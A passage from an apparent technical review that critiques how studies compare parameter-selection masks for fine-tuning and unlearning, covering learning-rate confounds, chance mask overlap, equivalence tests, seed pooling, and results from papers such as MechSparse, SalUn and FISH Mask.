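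The bias can also favor the random mask. If the learning rate suits that mask, training may diverge with an informed mask that has much higher curvature. This may be why training only "super weights" reduced a model to chance accuracy. Ha Xuan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 for every mask, so their rankings could partly reflect how well that rate suited each one.

Research on LoRA variants shows how far this can distort a comparison. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that 46 of 64 papers on these variants used a single fixed learning rate. When they compared standard LoRA with nine variants using tuned learning rates, the best results were mostly within 1–2 percentage points of each other. One variant, PiSSA, starts its adapters from the strongest directions in each weight matrix. The table gives accuracy on math problems for Gemma 3 1B with a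 batch size of 64.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00011 | 15.7% | 19.5% |
| 0.00036 | 19.7% | 20.6% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |
| Best for each method | 20.5% | 20.7% |

PiSSA leads by almost 4 points at the lowest of these learning rates and trails by more than 4 at the highest. On another model, Lee, Ko and colleagues found that PiSSA's largest curvature at the start of training was about ten times LoRA's, and that its best learning rate was about a tenth of LoRA's.

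Each mask should get its own search over the same widely spaced learning rates, with the best rate chosen on validation data. If the best rate is at the edge of the range, the search should extend past that edge. Of the 64 papers that Li and colleagues reviewed, only seven clearly used this kind of selection with at least three rates per method. Deletion tests without retraining don't need this search because they have no learning rate.

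### Chance overlap between masks

Researchers also compare masks directly by counting the parameters they share. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of parameters in both masks divided by the number in at least one. If two random masks each select a share r of the parameters, a given parameter is in both with probability r² and in at least one with probability 2r − r². The expected overlap is therefore about

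r² / (2r − r²) = r / (2 − r)

| Share selected | Chance overlap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.333 |
| 10% | 0.053 |
| 1% | 0.005 |

An overlap of 0.3 is slightly below chance for two 50% masks but about 60 times chance for two 1% masks. For masks that select shares r and s, chance overlap is rs/(r + s − rs). If r and s differ, the maximum overlap is below 1. For example, a 10% mask that lies entirely inside a 50% mask has an overlap of 0.2 with it.

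The formula also holds when only one of the masks is random. Any fixed mask has the same expected overlap with an independent random mask, even an oracle mask that marks the true location of the knowledge. Habbati and colleagues found that masks from SalUn, the unlearning method whose gradient mask they were testing, overlapped with random masks at the chance rate. They took this to mean that SalUn's choice of weights was indistinguishable from a random one, but the same overlap would be expected however SalUn chose its weights.

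They also define a specificity index, which rescales overlap so that chance is 0 and identical masks score 1:

specificity index = (observed overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap)

With 50% of the weights selected, SalUn masks for different image classes had an average overlap of 0.397. The overlap expected by chance is 0.333, so the index is (0.397 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.096, or about a tenth of the possible overlap beyond chance.

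The name is confusing because class-specific masks should overlap little and score low. Habbati and colleagues interpret 0.096 as weak specificity, partly because a mask for one class overlapped about as much with a mask computed from the retain set as with a mask for another class. A low index alone could mean either that each class depends on different weights or that the scores are mostly noise. To distinguish these, a researcher could compute two masks for the same class from separate halves of its examples. If they overlap much more than masks for different classes do, the scores reflect something specific to the class.

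Chance overlap rises when both masks concentrate on the same layers. Suppose two 10% masks each select half the weights in the same fifth of the network and none elsewhere. If their choices within that fifth are random, the expected overlap is 0.333, compared with 0.053 for masks drawn at random from the whole network. A better baseline is the average overlap between random masks that select as many weights in each layer as the original two.

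For small sets of heads, the probability of an overlap arising by chance is more informative than the average chance overlap. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compares sets of ten heads using the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability that two random sets share a given number of heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, two random sets of ten share at least two heads only 0.4% of the time, so a Jaccard overlap of 2/18, or 0.11, would be surprising. But if the two methods being compared only select from the same 200 heads, the probability rises to 8%.

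### Testing for equivalence

A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that two masks perform equally well. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero. When runs are few or noisy, even a large true difference may not produce surprising data, so a small experiment can easily miss a real advantage.

The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) is used to show equivalence. Before seeing the results, the researcher sets a margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter. The researcher then tests two null hypotheses, that the first mask is worse by at least the margin and that it is better by at least the margin. If both can be rejected at the 5% level, the masks count as equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on either side of zero.

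Suppose a researcher trains a model with a mechanistic mask and a magnitude mask in ten paired runs and sets a margin of 2 points. The standard error is the standard deviation of the ten differences divided by √10. The two test values are (2 + mean difference) / standard error and (2 − mean difference) / standard error, and both must exceed 1.83. The table gives three possible results.

| Mean difference | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Ordinary test | TOST |
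|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.4 to 1.4 | Not significant | Equivalent |
| 0.5 | 6 | −3.0 to 4.0 | Not significant | Not shown |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Significant | Equivalent |

In the first row, the standard error is 0.47, so the test values are 5.3 and 3.2 and both pass. The second row has the same mean difference, but the runs are too noisy to support either conclusion. In the third row, the mechanistic mask is reliably better, but by too little to matter under the chosen margin.

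Habbati and colleagues reported a real case like the second row. On one measure, SalUn's mask and a random mask differed by 1.2 points, which was not significant on the ordinary test. TOST with a margin of 5 points gave a p-value of 0.08, so it did not show equivalence either. They had 10 image classes and calculated that they would need about 40 to settle the question.

The choice of margin can decide the result. Habbati and colleagues set theirs partly from the variation between training runs, which was 3 to 4 points on one dataset. The drawback is that a noisier experiment gets a wider margin. It seems better to base the margin on the effect being tested. In the mixture-of-experts pruning test, for example, every score came within 2.4 points of the unpruned model on science questions. With a 5-point margin, even the worst score would have counted as equivalent to no pruning.

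### Seeds and pooled predictions

Retraining the same mask with a different random seed can change the result, because the seed affects the order of the data and other random choices. Only nine of the 64 papers that Li and colleagues reviewed clearly repeated training for both the new method and its main baseline and reported the resulting uncertainty. For random masks, a new seed should also draw a new mask, since one lucky draw would otherwise affect every run.

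Having several seeds doesn't help if the analysis ignores them. A common shortcut is to pool all the predictions and treat each as an independent observation. But predictions from the same run share whatever made that run good or bad. With S runs and n test items in each, the variance of the average score is roughly

(variance between runs) / S + (variance between items) / (S·n)

Pooling divides both variances by S·n, so the variance between runs contributes almost nothing to the standard error. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points between runs and 50 between items, with three runs of 200 items each. The correct standard error is 2.7 points, but pooling gives 2.0. With 2,000 items per run, the correct value falls only to 1.8, while the pooled value falls to 0.6. Adding test items makes the pooled result look more precise without reducing the variation between runs. If the runs share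 the same test items, as they usually do, the predictions are even less independent.

Ha Xuan and colleagues pooled 600 predictions (three runs on 200 test items) on a task of extracting names and dates from Swahili text. On a scale from 0 to 1, their patching-based mask scored 0.079 higher than a random mask, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.107. They acknowledge that such intervals can understate the uncertainty between seeds. The standard deviations across the three runs were 0.003 for the patching mask and 0.034 for the random one. An interval based on this variation between runs extends from about −0.01 to 0.16, or from 0.02 to 0.13 if both masks are assumed to vary equally. These intervals are two to three times as wide as the pooled one, and the first includes zero. Each run took 10 to 15 minutes, so seven more seeds for each mask would have taken about two to four hours.

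## Fine-tuning only the selected parts

Activation patching finds the components a model uses now. Selective fine-tuning should target the components that would improve the model most if trained, which may be different. Two 2026 papers tested how well the first set predicts the second. One compared patching with scores that take little compute to calculate, and the other compared circuits with random selection.

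### Patching against cheap scores

In *MechSparse*, from September 2026, Ha Xuan and colleagues adapted the open language model Ministral-8B to find people, organizations, places and dates in Swahili sentences. The model had to return each entity's text, type and position in JSON. Each run trained adapters for one pass through 1,024 examples, with a budget the paper gives as 0.25% of the model.

The patching score is normalized recovery on pairs of prompts that differ in an entity or its type. The main version also jointly patches some pairs of components in the same layer, because one component can compensate for another and hide its effect.

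The table gives averages over three seeds. "Exact format" is the share of answers with the right keys and value types. F1 combines the share of predicted entities that are correct with the share of real entities found. The last column shows the main measure and its standard deviation across seeds.

| Selector | Valid JSON | Exact format | Span F1 | Span and type F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation norm | 0.837 | 0.718 | 0.202 | 0.539 ± 0.004 |
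| Patching | 0.813 | 0.673 | 0.208 | 0.511 ± 0.003 |
| Magnitude | 0.820 | 0.677 | 0.204 | 0.496 ± 0.057 |
| Random | 0.808 | 0.595 | 0.195 | 0.433 ± 0.034 |
| Gradient/Fisher | 0.790 | 0.480 | 0.198 | 0.338 ± 0.045 |

The paper calculates its confidence intervals from the pooled predictions of all three seeds. The next table shows them alongside rougher intervals calculated from the variation between seeds.

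| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval, pooled | 95% interval, between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching minus activation norm | −0.028 | −0.048 to −0.007 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Patching minus magnitude | 0.015 | −0.011 to 0.042 | −0.13 to 0.16 |
| Patching minus random | 0.079 | 0.049 to 0.107 | −0.01 to 0.16 |
| Patching minus gradient/Fisher | 0.174 | 0.136 to 0.210 | 0.06 to 0.29 |
| Activation norm minus random | 0.106 | 0.078 to 0.135 | 0.02 to 0.19 |

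Activation norm outperforms patching either way, although three seeds give only a rough idea of how much results vary. Patching and magnitude perform too similarly to rank. Patching took about 1.7 GPU-hours, over 300 times as long as activation norm.

The gradient/Fisher mask did worse than random, which is surprising because its score should predict the effect of training. The learning rate may be the cause, since every mask was trained at the same rate and weights with high Fisher scores tend to have high curvature. This mask's exact-format result also varied the most between seeds (a standard deviation of 0.123), which would be consistent with unstable training. Without a separate learning-rate search for each mask, its last place is weak evidence against the score.

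### How much the masks differed

If all the selectors had picked nearly the same components, we could learn little about selection from their results. The table gives the Jaccard overlap between their masks.

| Pair of masks | All components | Heads | MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching and activation norm | 0.260 | 0.160 | 0.778 |
| Patching and magnitude | 0.203 | 0.079 | 0.861 |
| Patching and random | 0.080 | 0.051 | 0.344 |
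| Activation norm and magnitude | 0.367 | 0.245 | 0.917 |

The three informed masks mostly agree on MLP blocks but disagree on heads. Noise in the patching scores doesn't explain the disagreement. When Ha Xuan and colleagues repeated the single-component scoring with another seed, the heads selected with the two seeds overlapped by 0.56, far more than patching's heads overlapped with any other selector's.

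Activation norm also selected later layers more often, with 65% of its selections in the last third of the layers, compared with 46% for patching and 37% for both magnitude and random. Activations tend to grow in later layers regardless of the text, as Ding and colleagues found in another model, so activation norm may have performed best simply because it trained later layers. The experiment had no layer-matched control to test this, such as a random mask with 65% of its selections in the last third.

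The parameter budget is also hard to reconcile with the reported mask overlap. With the sizes given in the paper, adapters on all four attention matrices in all 36 layers would have 3.8 million parameters, and adapters on all 36 MLP blocks would have 14.2 million, for a total of 18 million. The paper reports about 15 million trained parameters for every mask. If that figure counts each parameter once, every mask must include at least 28 of the 36 MLP blocks, since attention can supply only 3.8 million. Any two sets of 28 blocks out of 36 share at least 20, an overlap of at least 0.56, but the reported overlap between the patching and random masks is 0.344.

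So either the random mask trained fewer parameters than the patching mask, or the 15 million figure includes some parameters more than once. In both cases, the patching mask's lead over the random mask could partly come from training more parameters. The comparison with activation norm looks more reliable, because those two masks contain similar MLP blocks, which hold most of the parameters.

### The explanation by output format

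Ha Xuan and colleagues attribute the better result from activation norm to the importance of output format in this task. They suggest that components with large activations handle the formatting every answer needs, such as braces, keys and type labels. Patching finds components that respond when the entity changes, so it should help with content. The main measure counts both format and content.

The evidence for the content half is very weak. Patching's lead over activation norm on span F1 is 0.006, about half a standard deviation, and all five selectors fall between 0.195 and 0.208. The format half has mixed support. Activation norm's exact-format score was higher by 0.045, but the standard deviations were 0.050 and 0.037. Patching did better on a looser check that required only a list of entities with a text and a type. It passed on 43 examples where activation norm failed, and the reverse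 happened on 24 (p = 0.027, again from pooled predictions). The paper therefore narrows its claim to type labels and positions. Another selector that compares clean and corrupted prompts, run with one seed, had the best span F1 (0.225). Its exact-format score (0.725) was also higher than activation norm's average, which doesn't fit a split between content and format.

Span F1 is hard to interpret. According to the paper, an answer is correct on the main measure only if both the span and the type match. The main measure should therefore be stricter than span F1, yet its scores are more than twice as high. Perhaps span F1 checks character positions, while the main measure compares the entity's text. If so, span F1 largely measures how well the model counts characters, which is a poor stand-in for finding the right content.

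Translation was meant as a contrast, because a translated sentence has no rigid format. With a 1.0% budget and one seed, the selectors were almost tied on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Activation norm scored 11.33, magnitude 11.28, patching 11.17 and random 11.04, and every reported interval for a difference included zero. For example, patching scored 0.13 higher than random, with an interval from −0.59 to 0.81. Ha Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that a score near 11 may be too low for any selector to show an advantage.

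A third possibility is that the budget was too large. Entity extraction at 1.0% also gave a near tie despite its strict format, with scores of 0.614 for magnitude, 0.604 for activation norm, 0.600 for random and 0.583 for patching. The paper gives this budget as about 60 million parameters with adapters of the same shape, but adapters of that shape on every component would have only 18 million. The 60 million must therefore count shared matrices repeatedly, and the paper says these runs predate its corrected count of shared key and value matrices. The masks may have included so many components that much the same adapters were trained whichever score ranked them, which would produce a tie on any task.

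The paper presents its rule (activation norm for rigid formats, patching perhaps for content) as preliminary, since patching did not score best on the main measure in any of the three experiments. It also does not measure whether either task depends on a small set of components. One proposed experiment, computing activation norm on text unrelated to the task, seems especially useful. If the resulting mask did equally well, activation norm's success could not come from routines specific to this format.

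### Circuits that move during training

Patching may also select the wrong components because the ones that matter change during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (May 2026) tracked circuits through fine-tuning in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. A circuit is a set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behavior on a task. In their study, each component is a single matrix, such as one head's query matrix or an MLP block's output matrix.

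They re-extracted the circuit 20 times in each of ten passes through the data. They measured its movement by circuit distance, which adds up how much each connection's causal effect has changed since the start. Attention connections usually moved more than MLP connections. On a task of continuing a repeated pattern, the distances were 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for MLP blocks, in the paper's scaled units. On factual questions from the zsRE dataset, they were 1.20 and 0.41. Circuits also moved on sets of 500 examples that the model already answered correctly.

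Some of this movement could be noise in finding the circuit. With the weights unchanged, Chen and colleagues also extracted circuits from two random fifths of the same data and correlated the rankings of their connections. For attention on arithmetic, the correlation was only 0.45. A better estimate of movement would subtract the distance between two such circuits, so that only changes beyond sampling noise count.

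To test whether the selection mattered, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a target task together with OpenBookQA, a set of four-choice science questions included to check whether the model kept its other abilities. They trained the whole model in one run, only the 800 components in the initial circuit in another, and 800 random components with the same split between attention and MLP in a third. Because MLP matrices are much larger than those of an attention head, matching the split meant that the last two runs trained roughly similar numbers of parameters.

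On arithmetic, both restricted runs beat full training, but the circuit did about as well as the random set. In the appendix's runs with 500 to 4,000 trained components, accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 with the circuit and from 0.72 to 0.75 with random components. Chen and colleagues report that the circuit did better only at 3,000 to 3,500 components, which is nearly 80% of the total. Two random 80% masks already have an expected overlap of 0.67, so selection can make little difference at that size, and a lead of a point or two could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues say that results varied little across five seeds, but they report representative runs without an interval for each size.

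Accuracy on OpenBookQA, the measure of retained ability, is even less informative. It was between 0.24 and 0.27 in these runs, about what guessing gives on four-choice questions, so it can't show whether either mask protected existing abilities.

The paper argues that localization looks more effective than it is because researchers mostly test it on factual knowledge, which depends on the slower-moving MLP blocks. After the model was trained to forget hazardous biology, its error rate on the forgotten questions was 0.736 with the circuit and 0.716 with random components. For the pattern-repeating skill, the figures were 0.955 and 0.952. The gap is larger for biology, as predicted, but a gap of two percentage points in one reported run is weak support.

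Extracting the circuit after a full fine-tuning run, then returning to the original weights and training only that circuit, beat both the initial circuit and random selection on arithmetic. So location can matter in this task, despite the initial circuit's near tie with random selection. But the method needs a complete fine-tuning run before selection, so a fair baseline should have access to the same run. Such a baseline could use movement scores or how far each weight moved. The main experiment has no magnitude, activation or Fisher mask, so it shows that the initial circuit was no better than random selection, but not that a score requiring little compute would have been better.

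Among circuit-finding methods, attribution patching scored 0.91 on a pronoun task, compared with 0.88 for direct patching and 0.84 for a learned mask. On arithmetic, the learned mask scored highest at 0.74, followed by attribution patching at 0.73 and direct patching at 0.71. Chen and colleagues suggest that gradients better predict the effects of training because training follows them. This is plausible, since the gradient determines the first training step by definition, but the evidence from these two tasks is mixed.

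### Fisher scores against random masks

Selecting weights with scores that take little compute has often worked better than selecting them at random. The best-known early example is FISH Mask, a 2021 method that trains only the weights with the highest Fisher scores. Sung and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning BERT-large, which has 330 million parameters, on a collection of language-understanding tasks called GLUE. Training the 0.5% of weights that FISH Mask selected gave an average score of 82.6, compared with 82.5 for training all the weights and 76.8 for training a random 0.5%.

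Part of the gap of 5.8 points may come from the learning rate. Sung and colleagues searched three rates for each task, the highest of which was 0.0001. Judging by the rates that worked best for Xu and Zhang's random masks, this may have been too low for a random 0.5% mask. (For a rival method that trains only bias terms, the search went up to 0.001.)

The gap's distribution across tasks fits this explanation fairly well. Judging whether sentences are grammatical accounts for 2.3 of the 5.8 points, with the random mask scoring 43.2 and the Fisher mask 61.6. Two other tasks with small training sets, RTE and MRPC, account for another 2.4. Seven passes through a small dataset give few training steps, so a learning rate that is too low lowers scores most on these tasks. But the random mask scored higher than the Fisher mask on STS-B, which is also small, so slow training probably doesn't explain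 the whole gap.

A second experiment in the same paper used much higher learning rates, up to 0.4, and the Fisher mask still clearly outperformed a random one. The experiment trained an image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of the weights active at a time. With a new mask each epoch, accuracy was 90.5% for Fisher and 74.8% for random. With one fixed Fisher mask, it was only 78.5%, so a mask that takes little compute to find can go out of date, just as a circuit can. With 10% of the weights active, fixing the mask lowered accuracy by less than a point, from 93.9% to 93.0%, so the problem seems to be worst when few weights are active.

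*FISH-Tuning* (Xue, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same selection to the parameters inside LoRA adapters. It starts with adapters in the last five layers of BERT and trains a subset of their parameters. The table gives average GLUE scores after training the parameters with the highest Fisher scores, a random set, or those with the lowest.

| Share of model trained | Highest Fisher | Random | Lowest Fisher |
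|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0057% | 68.90 | 68.74 | 66.71 |
| 0.0099% | 72.25 | 69.62 | 67.93 |
| 0.0142% | 72.64 | 71.89 | 71.86 |
| 0.0184% | 72.91 | 72.92 | 72.65 |

The largest budget equals the size of the adapters in four of the five layers, so all three masks contain most of the available parameters and a near tie is unsurprising. The gap is only 0.16 at the smallest budget, which is harder to explain if the Fisher ranking is as valuable as the paper claims.

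Xue and colleagues found a much larger difference when they trained 1% of the adapter parameters on grade-school math with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. With the Fisher mask, the model nearly reached its final accuracy after one pass through the data. With the random mask, this took about seven passes, and training the lowest-scoring parameters still gave zero accuracy after ten. Parameters with high squared-gradient scores should learn faster at first. Xue and colleagues did no hyperparameter tuning, so the random parameters might have learned as much at a higher learning rate, although they were still behind after ten passes at the rate used.

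*Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Rostami, Chen and Hosseini, 2026) selects weights using changes in Fisher scores rather than their size. The method starts with every weight trainable and splits each matrix into blocks. At intervals, it compares the distribution of Fisher scores in each block with the previous one, and permanently freezes blocks whose distribution has nearly stopped changing. On 19 image tasks with 800 training images each, it averaged 61.6% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for full fine-tuning and 57.1% for a fixed mask of the 2% of weights with the highest Fisher scores. It trained an average of 7.1 million of the model's 22 million parameters, while the fixed mask trained under half a million.

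To isolate the effect of the signal, Rostami and colleagues replaced it and kept the freezing procedure the same. The table gives averages over eight of the image tasks.

| Signal for freezing | Accuracy | Average parameters trained |
|---|---|---|
| Change in Fisher distribution | 82.7% | 7.0 million |
| Size of weight updates | 77.8% | 5.6 million |
| Size of Fisher scores | 76.0% | 11.6 million |
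| Size of gradients | 70.7% | 8.1 million |
| Random | 63.8% | 4.0 million |
| Change in size of Fisher scores | 37.2% | 1.0 million |

The versions trained very different numbers of parameters, despite some tuning of the freezing threshold. The average for Fisher size is particularly misleading because that version froze almost nothing on four tasks and soon froze almost everything on the other four. On CIFAR-100, where it trained an average of 1.7 million parameters, it reached 16.5%, compared with 57.1% for the full method. The table therefore shows how well each signal works with this threshold rule. Comparing the signals as rankings would require leaving the same number of parameters trainable for each one at every stage.

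The paper also compares the Fisher method with random subsets on crack detection in photographs, using three seeds. With the large image model SAM2-Large, F1 was 66.0 for the Fisher method and 63.5 for random subsets. On three crack datasets not used in training, random subsets scored about the same as the Fisher method (72.8 and 72.6). The two methods train the same number of weights only on average, because the Fisher method starts with every weight and ends with few, while the random subset stays the same size. Some of the Fisher method's advantage may come from the early period of full training. A comparison with random subsets that shrink on the same schedule would test this. The paper also uses one learning rate for all the signals.

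None of these comparisons searched a wide range of learning rates separately for each mask. Still, the Fisher results together make it likely that gradient information helps choose what to train when very few parameters are trained, because a large advantage remained in the CIFAR-10 experiment, which tried a wider range of rates. How much it helps in a pretrained language model is still unclear.

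### Which weights training changes

Of the tests above, only the one in *MechSparse* included weight magnitude, which roughly tied with patching. Two 2025 papers suggest that a plain magnitude mask is often the wrong form of this baseline for tests that train only the selected parts, and that the right form depends on the kind of training.

The first is *LIFT the Veil for the Truth*, by Liu, Pang and colleagues, about supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Their method, LIFT, replaces each weight matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps only its strongest directions, and selects the entries that are largest in the approximation. The authors call these principal weights. Take this matrix:

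| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The largest weight is the 5, so plain magnitude ranks it first. But the four 4s together form a direction of strength 8, while the 5 alone forms one of strength 5. A rank-1 approximation keeps only the stronger direction, so it leaves the 4s unchanged and sets the 5 to 0. LIFT would therefore select the 4s.

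Liu and colleagues report that training only the top 5% of principal weights beat full fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, while selecting weights by plain magnitude did poorly. Both selection methods need only the stored weights. So a mechanistic mask that beats plain magnitude in supervised fine-tuning may still perform worse than another score that uses no data.

This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the largest gradients tend to fall on small weights. Both can be true, because a weight can be small in the full matrix but large in the approximation if the weaker directions cancel the stronger ones at that entry. Also, a large gradient shows where the loss falls fastest at first, while LIFT's result concerns performance after training.

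Reinforcement learning seems to change different weights than supervised fine-tuning does. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning changes the principal weights, while reinforcement learning mostly avoids them and changes weights outside the strongest directions. They attribute this partly to reinforcement learning keeping the model's outputs close to what they were before each update, which favors directions of low curvature.

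The weights that change during full fine-tuning are not necessarily the only ones that could have learned the task. Xu and Zhang's random masks came close to full fine-tuning while training a tiny share of the weights, so many different sets can work with a suitable learning rate. Still, the two papers are good reason to test more than one magnitude mask. For supervised fine-tuning, the stronger baseline is probably magnitude after low-rank approximation. For reinforcement learning, it may be the smallest or least principal weights. If a mechanistic mask beats only the largest weights there, it may have beaten a set that reinforcement learning tends not to change.

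## Unlearning and editing only the selected parts

If a known part of a model stores a fact, changing only that part should remove the fact with little damage elsewhere. Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of some training data (the forget set) while keeping what the model learned from the rest (the retain set). Editing methods replace one fact with another, for example by making the model say that a certain basketball player plays golf.

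A successful edit alone doesn't show whether edits work better where the localization signal is stronger, whether the change had to happen there, or whether another place would have worked better. Researchers still often treat it as evidence that they found the right place, which *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) disputes. The paper studied causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the subject of a factual prompt and then restores hidden states one at a time. It found that edit success was largely unrelated to where causal tracing located the fact. In unlearning, a random mask tests whether the choice of location matters, because it shows how well a method works in places chosen at random.

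### SalUn's gradient mask

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, introduced a widely used unlearning method that trains only selected weights. It selects weights by gradient magnitude, computed from the mean gradient of the loss on the forget set:

mask = 1 if |∂L_forget/∂w| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold γ is usually the median, so the mask selects half of the weights. SalUn then gives each forget-set image a random wrong label and trains only the selected weights on those images together with the correctly labeled retain set.

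An unlearned model should match one retrained from scratch without the forget set. Fan and colleagues compared the two on four measures: accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and test images, and the result of a membership-inference attack, which tries to tell whether a model trained on a given image. In one experiment, they tried to make a ResNet-18 forget a random 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Random labeling differed from retraining by an average of 7.15 points without the mask and 1.15 points with it. Nearly all of the improvement was on the attack measure, where the gap fell from 24.5 points to 1.5. The gap in forget-set accuracy stayed at 2.4 points. The mask helped three other unlearning methods much less, reducing their average gaps by 0.1 to 1.4 points.

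These results compare a mask with no mask, so they can't show that the choice of weights matters. Any mask that limits how much the network changes might have helped. The search for good settings also covered SalUn's mask size, a setting that plain random labeling doesn't have.

Fan and colleagues used a random mask once, when they tried to stop an image generator from producing airplanes. Some airplane prompts then produced noise, and images of several other classes got worse. This is the right control, but the evidence is only example images for one forgotten class, without a score or repeated random draws.

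### Replacing the mask

In July 2026, Habbati and colleagues ran the missing control for image classifiers. They made a ResNet-18 forget one whole class at a time, using SalUn's random labels and published learning rate and varying only the mask. The trained networks no longer assigned any image of the forgotten class to that class.

They then tested whether they could still identify the forgotten class from the last hidden layer's activations. They averaged these activations over five images of the class and counted how many of its other images had activations closer to this average than to the average of any other class. The table gives this recovery rate over ten classes and three seeds.

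| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 94.3% | 67.9% |
| SalUn mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| No mask (all weights train) | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Fisher mask | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the four unlearned networks are within a point of each other and pass equivalence tests with a 5-point margin, but they are also within about a point of the network before unlearning. Unlearning with random labels changed the network's predictions but hardly affected how it groups the images internally, so even a mask that located the class perfectly might have scored the same as a random one.

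CIFAR-100 has the opposite problem, because recovery fell to the level of the retrained network with every mask, which left no room for one mask to do better. The masks also differed little, by at most 0.6 points, in a second test that trains a linear classifier on the network's features.

The Fisher mask adds less than it seems to, because Habbati and colleagues squared batch-averaged gradients, which makes the score close to squared gradient magnitude. A large overlap with SalUn's mask is therefore expected. The Jaccard overlap was 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.33 by chance.

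A 50% mask is also very large. SalUn and random masks still gave similar results on CIFAR-10 when they selected only 10% or 30% of the weights, but this check covered only three classes. The ablation studied only the forgetting of whole classes, so SalUn's mask may still matter for what it improved most, the membership-inference result after forgetting scattered images.

### Gradients in late layers

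Habbati and colleagues attribute the tie to the gradient's concentration in late layers. On CIFAR-10, the last two of ResNet-18's four stages and the output layer accounted for about 92% of the squared gradient of the forget loss. They argue that most of the update therefore happens in these layers regardless of the mask.

But in a standard ResNet-18, those layers also hold about 94% of the weights, so their average squared gradient per weight is slightly below the network's. About 92% of the weights selected by SalUn's mask are in these layers, compared with about 94% for a random mask. The masks act on the same layers mainly because those layers hold most of the weights.

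Habbati and colleagues also tested the explanation directly by freezing the last stage and the output layer, which left only 24.8% of the weights trainable, all of them earlier in the network. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%. Changing early weights changes the activations that reach later layers, so the network can stop giving an answer even if its late weights stay the same. They acknowledge that this result contradicts part of their explanation.

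The early mask did leave different features behind. On CIFAR-100, recovery of the forgotten class was 59.0% with the early mask and 25.5% with SalUn's mask. Tripling the learning rate left the early mask's recovery at 59.4%, so slow training probably doesn't explain the difference. The linear classifier still identified the class about equally well in both cases (92.2% and 92.5%). The choice of layers therefore affected how the features were arranged, but the choice of weights across the whole network had no visible effect. The shuffled pruning masks showed a similar pattern.

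### Three scores against random vectors

Language models allow a more detailed test because researchers have a specific hypothesis about where these models store facts. Each neuron in an MLP block has a value vector, which consists of its outgoing weights. The block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. One influential view is that the value vectors store the facts and the activations determine which facts the model retrieves.

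*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods for selecting value vectors on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, with 10% as the forget set. The methods score vectors as follows.

| Method | Score for a value vector |
|---|---|
| Activations | Size of the neuron's activation times the length of its value vector |
| WAGLE | Average over its weights of w·g_f − g_f·g_r/γ |
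| MemFlex | Selected if the forget gradient is large and points in a different enough direction from the retain gradient |

Here g_f and g_r are a weight's gradients on the forget and retain sets, and γ is the estimated average curvature. The first term of WAGLE's score is SNIP with the sign kept. The second lowers the score of weights whose gradients on the two sets have the same sign. MemFlex computes its forget gradient after replacing the answers with random ones. None of the three is a causal selector, so this experiment compares low-compute scores against random selection and includes no patching.

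Lee, Hwang and colleagues used extraction strength to measure how much a model still knows. If the model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to complete the rest correctly, its extraction strength is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Good unlearning lowers this number on the forget set and keeps it high on the retain set. Methods stop at different points in the trade-off between forgetting and retention, so a single comparison can favor one method because of where it stopped. They therefore mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in 21 proportions, plotted forgetting against retention, and measured the area under the curve.

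They also recorded TOFU's forget quality when general performance had dropped to 95% of its starting value. Forget quality measures how closely the model resembles one that never saw the forget set, and values closer to zero are better. The table shows results for training the top 10% of value vectors with NPO, an objective that lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten relative to a copy of the original model.

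| Selection | Llama 3.1 8B, area | Llama, forget quality | OLMo 2 7B, area | OLMo, forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |

Random selection is best in every column. For Llama, its lead in area over Activations and WAGLE is about as large as the standard deviation between random draws (0.005). Its lead for OLMo is much clearer.

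The learning rates also differed. Lee, Hwang and colleagues chose rates that brought each model close to complete forgetting. On Llama, the rate was six times as high for random vectors as for Activations or WAGLE. This is fairer than using one shared rate, but the rates weren't tuned for each mask's best trade-off, so some of the gap may still come from training settings.

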